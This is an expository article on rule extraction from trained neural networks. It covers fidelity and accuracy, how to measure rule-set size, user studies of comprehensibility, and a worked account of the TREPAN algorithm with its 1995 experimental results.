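# Rule extraction from neural networks: fidelity, rule-set size and global search methods

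## Turning a trained network into rules

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into a set of if-then rules, or a small decision tree, that gives nearly the same outputs. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant built expert systems on neural networks and wrote a routine that explained their inferences as rules. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and counted 81 distinct methods. Many date from the 1990s. Interest then declined, but it has returned in recent years along with the wider concern for explaining networks. Most methods suit shallow networks, those with few layers, which limits how far their results apply to deep ones.

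A classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "disease" or "healthy". A feedforward neural network computes this function in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a transfer function that usually squeezes it into a fixed range. The units between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden units. The output units produce numbers, so a last step converts these into a class, for instance by picking the unit with the highest value. Craven (1996) points out in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that an extracted rule describes the network together with this last step.

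People can inspect every weight in a trained network but still cannot understand what the network has learned. Craven gives several reasons. Typical networks of his time already had hundreds or thousands of weights. The hidden units combine features, so the effect of one feature on the output can depend on the values of others. Training also tends to spread a useful concept over many hidden units, and a single unit then has no clear meaning.

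### One function in four notations

Craven's smallest example has no hidden units at all. Five inputs, x1 to x5, are each true (1) or false (0), and the network outputs class 1 when

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0

and class 0 otherwise. Five such inputs allow only 32 different cases, and any network with discrete inputs and discrete classes has an exact description in finitely many rules. One rule for this network is IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5 THEN 1. Its three conditions bring the sum to 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and the inputs that the rule leaves open, x3 and x4, can only add 0 or 4. The sum stays positive, so the rule is valid. Without the condition NOT x5 the sum could fall to −3, and the shorter rule would misdescribe the network. Craven looks for rules that are valid and also maximally general, meaning that they stop being valid if they lose any condition.

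A decision tree expresses the same function by testing features in sequence. Each internal node tests a feature and sends the input down one branch, and each leaf holds a class.

```
x1?
  no  -> 0
  yes -> x2?
           yes -> x3?
                    yes -> 1
                    no  -> x5?   yes -> 0,  no -> 1
           no  -> x3?
                    no  -> 0
                    yes -> x5?   yes -> 0,  no -> 1
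```

The table sets this tree beside three other ways of writing the function. All four give the network's answer on all 32 inputs.

| Notation | The function | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | the tree above | 6 internal nodes, 7 leaves |
| Unordered rule set | IF x1 AND x2 AND x3 THEN 1; IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5 THEN 1; IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 THEN 1; default 0 | 3 rules, 9 conditions |
| Ordered rule list | IF NOT x1 THEN 0; else IF x2 AND x3 THEN 1; else IF x5 THEN 0; else IF NOT x2 AND NOT x3 THEN 0; else 1 | 4 rules, 6 conditions |
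| Rule with an m-of-n test | IF x1 AND 2-of-{x2, x3, NOT x5} THEN 1; default 0 | 1 rule, 4 conditions |

Each rule in the unordered rule set is true by itself, so the reader can take them in any order. All three rules here assign class 1, so they cannot conflict. When rules for different classes cover the same input, an unordered set also needs a way to resolve the conflict, such as a vote. The default class applies to inputs that no rule covers.

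The ordered list has fewer conditions, but its rules depend on their position. Its third rule, IF x5 THEN 0, is false by itself because the network gives class 1 when x1, x2, x3 and x5 are all true. The rule holds only for inputs that match neither of the first two rules, so a reader needs those two to understand it.

An m-of-n test is true when at least m of its n listed conditions hold. It is only slightly shorter than the equivalent plain AND rules when the list is short, but the saving grows quickly with more conditions. A test for at least 5 of 10 conditions takes one line, while an unordered rule set needs 252 rules of five conditions each, and a decision tree that tests one feature per node needs 461 internal nodes. Craven holds that m-of-n rule sets are often more concise and easier to understand than the equivalent sets of plain AND rules. These counts support the claim about conciseness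 but don't measure how easily readers understand the rules.

### The task

In *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a conference paper from the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik define the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that people can understand and that classifies inputs as the network does. In his thesis, Craven requires only that the description closely approximate the network's behaviour. An exact translation may be far too long to read if the network is large or the features are real-valued, so most methods accept some disagreement between the rules and the network. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer.

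Rule extraction resembles ordinary machine learning, but an ordinary learner has only a fixed set of examples with their true labels. In rule extraction, the target is the function that the network computes, so the network can label any input, including artificial ones that nobody has observed. Such an input is called a query. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm TREPAN relies on queries to grow a decision tree. Each split in a tree divides the examples among the branches, so a conventional algorithm has to choose its lower splits based on very few examples, whereas TREPAN can use queries to get as many more as it needs.

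Even when the goal is readable rules, Craven sees a reason to train a network first. On some problems networks predict better than methods that learn trees or rules directly from data, and the extracted rules may keep part of that advantage. Another reason to extract rules is to understand how a particular network behaves, and the two goals can call for different rules.

### Two purposes

In 2004, Zhou distinguished two goals of rule extraction. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand what a trained network does, while rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce an accurate and readable classifier, with the network as a tool. In his view, the field had confused the two by asking for both high fidelity and high accuracy (the share of inputs on which a model gives the true label).

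Fidelity and accuracy conflict on any input that the network gets wrong. In a problem with two classes, the rules must either repeat the error, which lowers accuracy, or give the true label, which lowers fidelity. Zhou had seen this in practice with an algorithm that he and colleagues published in 2003. Depending on its configuration, it could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or with high accuracy and moderate fidelity. He proposed ignoring fidelity when the goal is a good readable classifier, and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. In the second case, he argued, rules that are more accurate than the network should even be distrusted, because they do not describe how it works. For example, an auditor checking a network that a bank already uses needs rules that reproduce the network's mistakes.

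The choice between fidelity and accuracy can matter more when the network makes more errors. Measured on the same inputs, the two can differ by at most the network's error rate, because they diverge only where the network is wrong. The gap is at most five percentage points for a network with a 5% error rate, but at a 20% error rate it can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two methods.

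Both purposes remain in the literature, often under the same name. *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, for example, treats extraction as a way to turn an opaque, accurate model into a transparent one, and examines whether the characteristics of a data set can show in advance that the transparent model will be accurate. The answer concerns the classifier that extraction produces and may reveal little about the network it was extracted from.

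### What a method has access to

The usual classification of extraction methods comes from *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Later authors call it the ADT taxonomy, from the initials of the three surnames. It sorts methods along five dimensions: the form of the rules, how the method uses the network's internals (called translucency), how much it depends on a particular architecture or training procedure, the quality of the rules, and how much computation the method needs. Translucency has become the main way of dividing up the field.

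Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs to find rules that lead directly from the features to the class. TREPAN works this way, and Craven and Shavlik note that it would apply equally to other opaque classifiers. The drawback is that all the method's information about the network comes from the inputs it tries.

Decompositional extraction has access to the hidden units and the weights. It finds rules for each unit in terms of the units that feed it, and then joins the pieces. Craven illustrates this with a network of three hidden units:

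- h1 is on when x1 AND x2
- h2 is on when x2 AND x3 AND x4
- h3 is on when x5
- the output is 1 when h1 OR h2 OR h3

Substituting the first three lines into the fourth removes the hidden units and leaves three rules about the inputs: IF x1 AND x2 THEN 1, IF x2 AND x3 AND x4 THEN 1, and IF x5 THEN 1. This step depends on treating each hidden unit as either on or off. Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often take values in between, and that rules about single units may not mean anything to a reader when the network spreads its concepts over many units.

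Eclectic extraction, the mixed class, uses the network's internals but produces rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. Zhou's example is DEDEC, which examines the weights to rank the input features before extracting rules about them. Three years after the original survey, *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended the taxonomy with a fourth class, "compositional", mainly for methods that turn recurrent networks (networks with feedback connections) into finite-state machines.

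The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* introduced validity interval analysis, which tests a proposed rule by computing the range of values each unit can take when the rule's conditions hold. Zhou classifies the method as pedagogical because its rules connect inputs to outputs, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify it as eclectic because it needs the weights to compute the ranges. The eclectic label fits better if a pedagogical method must work on any black box.

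### Greedy and global search

The word "global" has several meanings in this literature. A global explanation describes the network's behaviour on all inputs, whereas a local explanation covers its decision on a single input. Of the 81 methods counted in El Mekkaoui and colleagues' review, 78 give global explanations. Global search is a way of finding rules, whatever the scope of the explanation. TREPAN finds a global explanation by greedy search. The review also describes a method that explains one decision at a time with a short program, which it finds by simulated annealing, a technique that repeatedly alters a complete candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one. Craven's thesis instead calls pedagogical methods "global" and decompositional methods "local".

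An extraction method of any scope has to search a large space of possible rules. In a plain AND rule, each true-or-false feature can appear as is, appear negated or be absent, so n features give 3ⁿ possible rules. That is 243 rules for the five-input example and about 3.5 billion for twenty inputs. There are far more rule sets, since those 243 rules combine into about 2.4 million different sets of three. Zhou cites a result by Mostefa Golea that extracting rules from a network is in many cases NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The same is true of learning rules directly from data.

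Greedy search builds a tree or rule set by taking the best next step, without revising earlier steps. Tree-growing algorithms such as C4.5, a standard program of the 1990s, start at the root. At each node they score every available test, split the examples on the best one, and repeat in each branch. A common score is information gain, the number of bits by which a test reduces uncertainty about the class. Over the 32 inputs of the example network, x1 gains 0.31 bits, x2, x3 and x5 gain 0.06 bits each, and x4 gains nothing, so x1 goes at the root. When x1 is false, the class is always 0 and that branch ends. When x1 is true, x2, x3 and x5 tie, and taking the first in each tie gives the tree shown earlier. C4.5 may later prune the tree by replacing a subtree with a leaf or with one of that subtree's branches, but it does not go back and choose a different test for the root. Greedy methods for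 rule lists similarly find one good rule, set aside the inputs it covers, and look for the next rule among the rest.

Global search scores and changes whole trees or rule sets. It starts from one or more complete candidates and can change any part of them. It may delete a rule, add a condition to another, or exchange parts between two candidates, and it then scores each altered candidate as a whole. Some methods, such as genetic algorithms, choose their changes partly at random, while others use mathematical optimisation. Even a long global search guarantees the best rule set only if it checks every candidate or proves that those it skipped could not be better. A thorough search through single rules is not global search, because it does not score the rule set as a whole. For example, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano's 1988 method, which Craven describes, worked through possible rules from short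 to long and tested each one separately against the network.

For the example network, a global search might compare the three-rule set in the table with a set that contains only IF x1 AND x2 THEN 1 and the default class 0. The single rule matches the network's output on 28 of the 32 inputs and has two conditions, while the three rules match it on all 32 and have nine conditions in total. Which set scores higher depends on the penalty for each condition.

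## Measuring fidelity and rule-set size

Fidelity depends on the inputs as well as on the rules. Write N(x) for the class that the network gives to an input x, R(x) for the class that the rules give, and D for a distribution of inputs, which specifies how often each input occurs. Fidelity over D is the probability that the two classes agree:

fidelity = P[R(x) = N(x)] when x comes from D

Researchers usually estimate this probability from a sample of n inputs:

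estimated fidelity = (number of sampled inputs with R(x) = N(x)) / n

Zhou's definition measures fidelity on a test set. The test inputs should be new to the extraction method, because rules tend to agree with the network more often on the inputs used to extract them. The estimate has a standard error of about √(F(1 − F)/n), where F is the fidelity and n is the number of test inputs. At 90% fidelity and 200 test inputs, this is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 86% to 94%. A two-point difference between methods on such a test set could easily be due to chance.

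### The choice of inputs

Craven's five-input network outputs class 1 when x1 is true and at least two of x2, x3 and NOT x5 hold. A shorter description is IF x1 AND x2 THEN 1, with class 0 as the default. Suppose the features describe patients, and x2 and x3 are symptoms that always occur together. The short rule then agrees with the network on every real patient, so its fidelity on them is 100%. If both symptoms are present, they satisfy the 2-of-3 test, and if both are absent, the test fails whatever the value of x5.

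Drawing each feature independently removes the correlation between the two symptoms. If x1 is true for 80% of patients and each symptom for 40%, independent draws at these frequencies create some artificial patients with only one symptom. The rule disagrees with the network on patients with x1 and x2 but not x3 when x5 is true, and on patients with x1 and x3 but not x2 when x5 is false. Patients with only x2 are as common as patients with only x3, so the frequency of x5 does not affect the total. The rule and the network disagree on 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 19.2% of the artificial patients, and fidelity falls to 80.8%. On uniformly drawn inputs, where all 32 combinations are equally likely, fidelity is 87.5%.

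The right distribution for measuring fidelity depends on what the reader wants to know. An auditor who asks how a network treats a bank's customers needs inputs that resemble those customers, while an engineer who worries about unusual cases needs a wider range. Methods that create their own queries need particular care. TREPAN, for example, draws queries one feature at a time from distributions estimated on the training data, so it may agree with the network more or less often on those queries than on real inputs.

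A rule set can have perfect fidelity on real data and still not show which inputs the network uses. In the patient example, IF x1 AND x3 THEN 1 also scores 100%, and neither rule mentions x5. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of 12 ways of approximating random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees. In simulations with linear effects, a linear model reproduced the forest's predictions well, but its use of variables bore little resemblance to the forest's. In two other simulations, a single tree taken from the forest matched the forest's use of variables best and its predictions worst. The paper concludes that agreement on predictions is not enough to explain a forest. Its experiments did not include neural networks, but the patient example shows that the problem can arise with any model whose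 input features are correlated.

### What two accuracies reveal about fidelity

If a network and a rule set have similar accuracy, it is easy to assume that they behave alike. With two classes, their accuracies limit the fidelity but don't determine it. Let e1 be the network's error rate and e2 the error rate of the rules on the same inputs, and let b be the share of inputs on which both are wrong. When exactly one of them is wrong, they disagree. When both are wrong, they agree, because only one wrong class exists. The network alone is wrong on a share e1 − b, and the rules alone on a share e2 − b, so

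fidelity = 1 − (e1 − b) − (e2 − b) = 1 − e1 − e2 + 2b

The overlap b cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed the smaller error rate. These two extremes give

1 − (e1 + e2) ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |e1 − e2|

Similar accuracy does not show that rules behave like the network. If a network is 90% accurate and the rules are 88% accurate, the network makes 10 errors on 100 inputs and the rules make 12. If they share no errors, they disagree on 22 inputs and fidelity is 78%. If the rules repeat all 10 of the network's errors, they disagree on only 2 inputs and fidelity is 98%. If the errors were statistically independent, fidelity would be about 80.4%, so a score of 80% would not be evidence that the rules reproduced the network's mistakes.

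Given the measured fidelity F, the same equation gives the overlap, b = (F + e1 + e2 − 1)/2. At 90% fidelity, the rules in the example repeat 6 of the network's 10 errors. With three or more classes, the two limits still hold, but the formula for b does not, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree.

A network's accuracy and its rules' fidelity are sometimes enough to show the minimum share of the network's errors that the rules repeat. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, extracted rules from a simple graph network, a model that classifies items from their own features and those of their neighbours. On Cora, a data set of 2,708 papers linked by citations, the network had 74.4% accuracy and the rules had 90.7% fidelity. The network was therefore wrong on 25.6% of the test papers, and the rules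 gave a different answer from the network on 9.3%. Even if all those differences were on papers the network got wrong, the rules would still have repeated about 64% of its wrong answers.

A condition in these rules is true only if a feature belongs to a minimal set that fixes the network's answer for the paper being classified. Finding this set requires the network and its answer, so the conditions may already contain information about the class that the rules are supposed to predict. Their fidelity of 90.7% is therefore not directly comparable with the same score from rules about the original features, which lack this advantage.

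### The constant answer as a baseline

High fidelity is easy to reach when the network gives one answer most of the time. Suppose it classifies 950 of 1,000 patients as healthy. A rule set with no conditions and the default class "healthy" then has 95% fidelity. A rule set with 96% fidelity may match every "healthy" answer but find only 10 of the 50 patients whom the network classifies as ill.

The constant answer is therefore the baseline to beat. If F0 is its fidelity, the share of the remaining gap that the rules close is

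(F − F0) / (1 − F0)

For the rules at 96% this is 0.01/0.05, or 20%. F0 has to be calculated from the network's predictions, not the true labels, because a network may predict a rare class more or less often than it occurs. Fidelity within each class the network predicts is also useful, and here it would be 100% for "healthy" and 20% for "ill".

The table shows the correction applied to the short rule from the patient example, assuming that x1 is independent of the symptoms and, for the independent draws, that x5 is true half the time.

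| Source of the inputs | Fidelity of the rule | Fidelity of the constant answer 0 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Features drawn independently | 80.8% | 68% | 40% |
| Uniform draws | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |

Recent studies do not always allow for imbalance. Mairhöfer and colleagues measured accuracy on classification tasks with a score that gives every class equal weight, but they measured fidelity as the share of test cases on which the rules and the forest agreed. Cavalcante and Rocha give no score for a constant answer. One method they tested reached 69.7% fidelity on PubMed, a data set with three classes. Always giving the most common answer would score at least 33%, and possibly much more, so it is hard to tell how good 69.7% is.

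### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

The 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle lists fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility as criteria for rule quality. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training runs classify test examples in the same way. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. Fidelity and accuracy conflict on examples the network misclassifies, which Zhou calls a dilemma. Rules with 100% fidelity have the same accuracy as the network.

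The conflict matters most when the rules are more accurate than the network, which several research groups had reported by 2004. If the network has 90% accuracy and the rules have 93%, the limits derived earlier cap fidelity at 97%, and raising it further would make the rules less accurate. Zhou suspected that whether rules outperform the network depends partly on the amount of training data and the complexity of the task and the network, but he did not establish the causes.

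Zhou proposes judging rules by either fidelity or accuracy, depending on their purpose, and by consistency and comprehensibility in both cases. The purpose determines which score should rank the methods, but reporting both is still useful because readers who also know the network's accuracy can work out how many of its errors the rules repeat, at least with two classes. A method that aims for accuracy may still query the network and learn from its outputs, since Zhou's argument concerns how to judge the finished rules.

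### Counting size

Rule-set size has no single definition either. The next table compares two decision trees whose tests each have a yes branch and a no branch. In the chain tree, each "yes" leads to a class and each "no" leads to the next test. In the balanced tree, every path has three tests. The symbol count includes every feature name, AND, NOT and class label.

| Count | Chain tree | Balanced tree |
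|---|---|---|
| Internal nodes | 6 | 7 |
| Rules, with one rule per leaf | 7 | 8 |
| Conditions in those rules | 27 | 24 |
| Symbols in those rules | 75 | 60 |
| Conditions in an equivalent ordered list | 6 | 12 |

The chain tree is smaller when measured by nodes or rules, while the balanced tree is smaller when measured by conditions or symbols. The order reverses again for ordered rule lists, because each rule can omit conditions that earlier rules have already settled. A method that minimises one of these counts can therefore do worse than another method on a different count.

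Average rule length is especially easy to misread because it can fall when the rule set grows. For example, adding a redundant one-condition rule to three rules of three conditions each lowers the average from 3 to 2.5. On Citeseer, another citation data set, Cavalcante and Rocha report averages of 9.49 conditions per rule for their method and 9.64 for an earlier one, LogicXGNN, but the methods produced 72 and 445 rules respectively, or roughly 680 and 4,290 conditions in total.

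A change of notation can also shrink a model. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) took rules that another method had extracted from neural networks on two credit-scoring data sets and compared how compactly decision tables and decision diagrams could represent them. A decision diagram is like a tree, except that branches can join again. The tree for Craven's five-input network tests x5 in two places with the same outcomes, so a diagram can merge these two tests, reducing the total from six to five.

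### Whether smaller means easier to understand

All these counts are proxies for the effort a person needs to understand the rules, which only a user study can measure. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions test weighted sums of features. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a classifier and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent. The study recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence. The results favoured decision tables, so comprehensibility can depend on format as well as size.

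*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) varied size within one format. Its survey had 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Of the 69 respondents, who included data-mining experts and students, 52 answered every question. The average difficulty ratings of 11 trees correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with tree depth. This is good evidence for using the number of leaves to measure the difficulty of small trees, but it rests on 11 averages, and respondents rated none of the trees as difficult on average.

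Response time depended most on how deep into the tree respondents had to go to answer a question. When they classified cases, a longer path to the relevant leaf significantly raised response time in 13 of 18 comparisons, with the number of leaves and branches per node held constant, but did not change the number of correct answers. For this reason, Piltaver and colleagues propose measures that can weight each leaf by the share of cases that reach it. If half of the remaining cases leave the chain tree at every test, a reader needs about two tests per case on average, compared with three in the balanced tree. However, their best weighted measure correlated at 0.94 with the ratings, slightly lower than the plain leaf count.

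Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) give the most detailed numbers for rule sets in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the time limit. Participants used handwritten rule sets to work out which foods or medicines suited fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether a changed input would alter the result. In the experiments on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines.

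Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six. Repeating the same conditions in more lines had no significant effect. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of this work, also found that lines and new concepts slowed readers much more than repetition did. Lage and colleagues were surprised that people answered faster when a concept was spelled out within longer lines than when it had its own name and line. Splitting a rule set into short named parts may therefore slow readers down.

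None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The study screened out people who failed the practice questions and told the rest to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably showed up as extra time. Response time depended more on the kind of question than on length. In the length experiments, questions about a changed input took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, while going from 2 lines to 10 added about 9 seconds. The paper's text describes the effect of length as significant only for the food task, but its table gives stronger statistical evidence for the medicine task.

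Other user studies make the link between size and understanding less clear. In 2011 Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of trees and rule sets. Piltaver and colleagues cite the result as evidence that complexity makes classifiers harder to understand, while Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can be easier to interpret. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and co-authors, in which people described a classifier's decisions faster and more accurately from unordered rule sets than from ordered lists. The chain tree takes only 6 conditions as an ordered list, but that count doesn't include the effort of keeping track of the earlier rules.

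These experiments support preferring fewer leaves or lines among models that fit on one page, but they provide little evidence on whether a person would understand 77 rules any better than 318.

### What a fair fidelity-size curve holds fixed

A fidelity-size curve shows the fidelity a method reaches at each rule-set size. Two curves are comparable only if they describe the same trained network, measure fidelity on the same unseen inputs and count size the same way. Both methods should also be allowed the same kinds of condition, since one m-of-n test can replace hundreds of ordinary rules. Methods that query the network need equal budgets of queries and computing time. A method that tries thousands of candidates should choose among them on one set of inputs and report fidelity on another, because the best score on the first set is partly due to luck.

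Every curve starts at the constant answer, which has zero conditions. Readers can then look for the Pareto front, the candidates that no other candidate beats on fidelity or size without doing worse on the other. Single results for each method give much less information. Cavalcante and Rocha limited both methods to trees of depth 12, but on Cora the trees gave 77 rules for their own method and 318 for LogicXGNN. Their method also had higher fidelity, but the result does not show how LogicXGNN would have done with 77 rules. On a synthetic data set, both methods reached 100% fidelity, LogicXGNN with four rules and their method with six.

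Mairhöfer and colleagues tried to match sizes directly. For most of the tree methods, they required each leaf to hold at least 10% of the training cases, which limits a tree to ten leaves and nine splits. They set a similar limit for two of the rule methods, counting each condition as one split, but they could not control the size of every method. A shared limit can also favour trees over rules, because a split is not always equivalent to one condition. A ten-leaf tree written as one rule per leaf has between 34 and 54 conditions, depending on its shape. An ordered list needs fewer, but often still more than nine.

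## TREPAN: growing a decision tree by querying the network

TREPAN starts with a single leaf, grows the tree one test at a time, and stops at a size the user sets. Craven and Shavlik designed it in 1995 and modeled it on ordinary tree learners such as C4.5. The main addition is that TREPAN also queries the network.

### Labels and queries

TREPAN first runs every training example through the network and replaces the true label with the network's prediction, so the tree learns the network's mistakes along with its correct predictions.

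TREPAN then estimates each feature's distribution from the training data. For a discrete feature, it counts how often each value occurs. For a continuous feature, it uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed value and averages the curves. To create a query, it draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution, independently of the other features.

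A query is useful at a given node only if it satisfies every test on the path from the root. TREPAN applies these tests as it draws each input. If the path requires x1 > 0.4, it draws x1 only from values above 0.4. Drawing inputs freely and discarding those that end up elsewhere in the tree becomes slow in deep trees. If one input in 1,000 reaches a node, collecting 1,000 queries there takes about a million draws.

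An m-of-n test on the path is harder to enforce when drawing inputs, because an input can satisfy it in several ways. Craven's 1996 thesis gives an example with two features. Feature x1 is uniform between 0 and 1, x2 is true half the time, and the path requires both x1 > 0.4 and 1-of-{x1 < 0.6, x2}. Given x1 > 0.4, the condition x1 < 0.6 has probability 1/3 and x2 has probability 1/2. TREPAN picks one of these two conditions to enforce, with probabilities in the same ratio (2/5 and 3/5), and then draws values that satisfy both x1 > 0.4 and the chosen condition.

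The result only approximates the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, although Craven describes it as that distribution. In his example, both conditions hold in 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 40% of the queries. If inputs were drawn freely and those that failed the test were discarded, both would hold in 25%. The shortcut therefore over-represents inputs that satisfy more conditions than the test needs.

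TREPAN never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path. Without this restriction, finding an input that satisfies all the tests could be NP-hard.

### Choosing a leaf to expand

When a tree has a size limit, the order in which it grows matters. TREPAN always expands the leaf n with the largest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

In the score reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at leaf n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those inputs on which the leaf's class matches the network's. The score is therefore the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf and that the network classifies differently, which is the most that splitting the leaf could add to the tree's fidelity. A leaf with 10% of the inputs and 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so it is split before a leaf with 40% of the inputs and 90% fidelity, which scores 0.04.

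### Building a test

To split a leaf, TREPAN adds queries until it has enough examples there and then scores every test on a single feature. The score is the gain ratio, which divides the information gain by the information in the split itself. For a yes/no test that is true for a share p of the examples, the divisor is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even split has a divisor of 1 bit, and a lopsided split has a smaller one, which raises its score.

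The best single-feature test is the starting point for an m-of-n test. TREPAN extends it by hill climbing, which means that it keeps making changes that improve the score and stops when none does. It has two kinds of change, called operators:

- Add a condition and keep m the same, as in 2-of-{a, b} → 2-of-{a, b, c}.
- Add a condition and raise m by one, as in 2-of-{a, b} → 3-of-{a, b, c}.

The five-input network from Craven's thesis illustrates the search. It gives class 1 when x1 is true and at least two of x2, x3 and NOT x5 hold. Suppose that all 32 inputs are equally likely and that TREPAN has made enough queries to estimate every frequency exactly. At the root, 8 of the 32 inputs belong to class 1, so the uncertainty about the class is h(8/32) = 0.811 bits. Testing x1 separates 16 inputs that are all in class 0 from 16 that are evenly divided between the classes, which leaves 0.5 bits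 and gives a gain of 0.311. No other single feature gives a larger gain. The table shows the rest of the search, which takes the best change at each step and the first one in a tie.

| Test at the root | Inputs for which it is true | Class 1 among them | Class 1 among the rest | Information gain | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 2-of-{x1, x2} | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.298 | 0.367 |
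| 3-of-{x1, x2, x3} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.294 | 0.540 |
| 3-of-{x1, x2, x3, NOT x5} | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0.586 | 0.654 |

Any further condition lowers the gain ratio, so TREPAN puts the last test at the root. The 22 inputs that fail it are all in class 0, so that branch ends. The other branch has 10 inputs, 8 of them in class 1, so its leaf scores 10/32 × 0.2 = 0.0625 and TREPAN expands it next. x1 is false for only the two class 0 inputs in this branch, so a test of x1 finishes the tree.

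The resulting tree matches the network on every input with two internal nodes and five conditions, while the tree of single-feature tests needed six internal nodes. A tree that tests x1 first and 2-of-{x2, x3, NOT x5} second needs only four conditions, but TREPAN does not revise the root test after choosing it. Hill climbing on plain information gain would have stopped at x1, because the first extension lowers the gain from 0.311 to 0.298, and would then have found the four-condition tree.

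Craven switched to information gain in his thesis, because gain ratio corrects a bias towards tests with many outcomes and all TREPAN's tests have two. He also replaced hill climbing with a beam search that keeps the two best candidates at each step, because a feature and its negation score the same on their own. If the network computes 2-of-{NOT x1, NOT x2, NOT x3}, for example, a search can reach that test from NOT x1 but not from x1. To limit the length of tests, TREPAN extends a test only if this changes the division of the examples by a statistically significant amount, and after the search it tries deleting each condition in turn.

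### Stopping

A node becomes a leaf for good when the network almost certainly gives nearly all its inputs the same class. TREPAN keeps querying until the probability that the most common class covers less than 1 − ε of the inputs is below δ. Craven and Shavlik set both parameters to 0.05. If every input so far has had the same answer, the number required is

z²(1 − ε)/ε

according to the derivation in Craven's thesis, where z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. This comes to 52 inputs. A leaf that passes may still disagree with the network on a few per cent of the inputs that reach it.

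The other stopping rule is a limit on the number of internal nodes. The tree grows one internal node at a time, always where a split could raise fidelity the most, so a single run produces a sequence of trees and a full curve of fidelity against size. The thesis version measures the fidelity of each tree on held-out examples and selects the highest. It then merges any subtree whose leaves all give the same class into a single leaf, which makes the tree smaller without changing its predictions.

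### The 1995 experiment

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class data sets: heart disease (303 patients, 13 features), votes in the US Congress (435 members, 15 features), promoters, the DNA sequences that start the reading of a gene (468 examples, 57 features), and protein-coding regions of DNA (20,000 examples, 64 features). They made the voting task harder by removing one feature, the vote on a freeze in physicians' fees. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. TREPAN considered at least 1,000 training examples and queries in total before each split. Each tree could have at most 15 internal nodes.

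The comparison included C4.5 and ID2-of-3, an earlier tree learner that uses m-of-n tests. Both learned from the true labels without querying the network. All figures are averages over cross-validation test sets, with each part of the data serving once as the test set.

| Data set | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
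| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of both other learners on all four data sets, but less accurate than the networks. The advantage over the other learners was statistically significant on every data set except promoters.

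The paper doesn't report C4.5's fidelity, but the accuracies put an upper limit on it. On heart disease, C4.5 was 13.5 points less accurate than the network, so its fidelity was at most 86.5%, well below TREPAN's 94.1%. On the other data sets, the limit is above TREPAN's score, so it doesn't show which method had higher fidelity.

The trees repeated about 90% of the network's errors on heart disease, 83% on voting, 58% on protein coding and 40% on promoters. These shares can be calculated from the same figures because each task has two classes. An auditor using the extracted tree to find the promoter network's mistakes would have missed most of them, although the tree was only three percentage points less accurate than the network.

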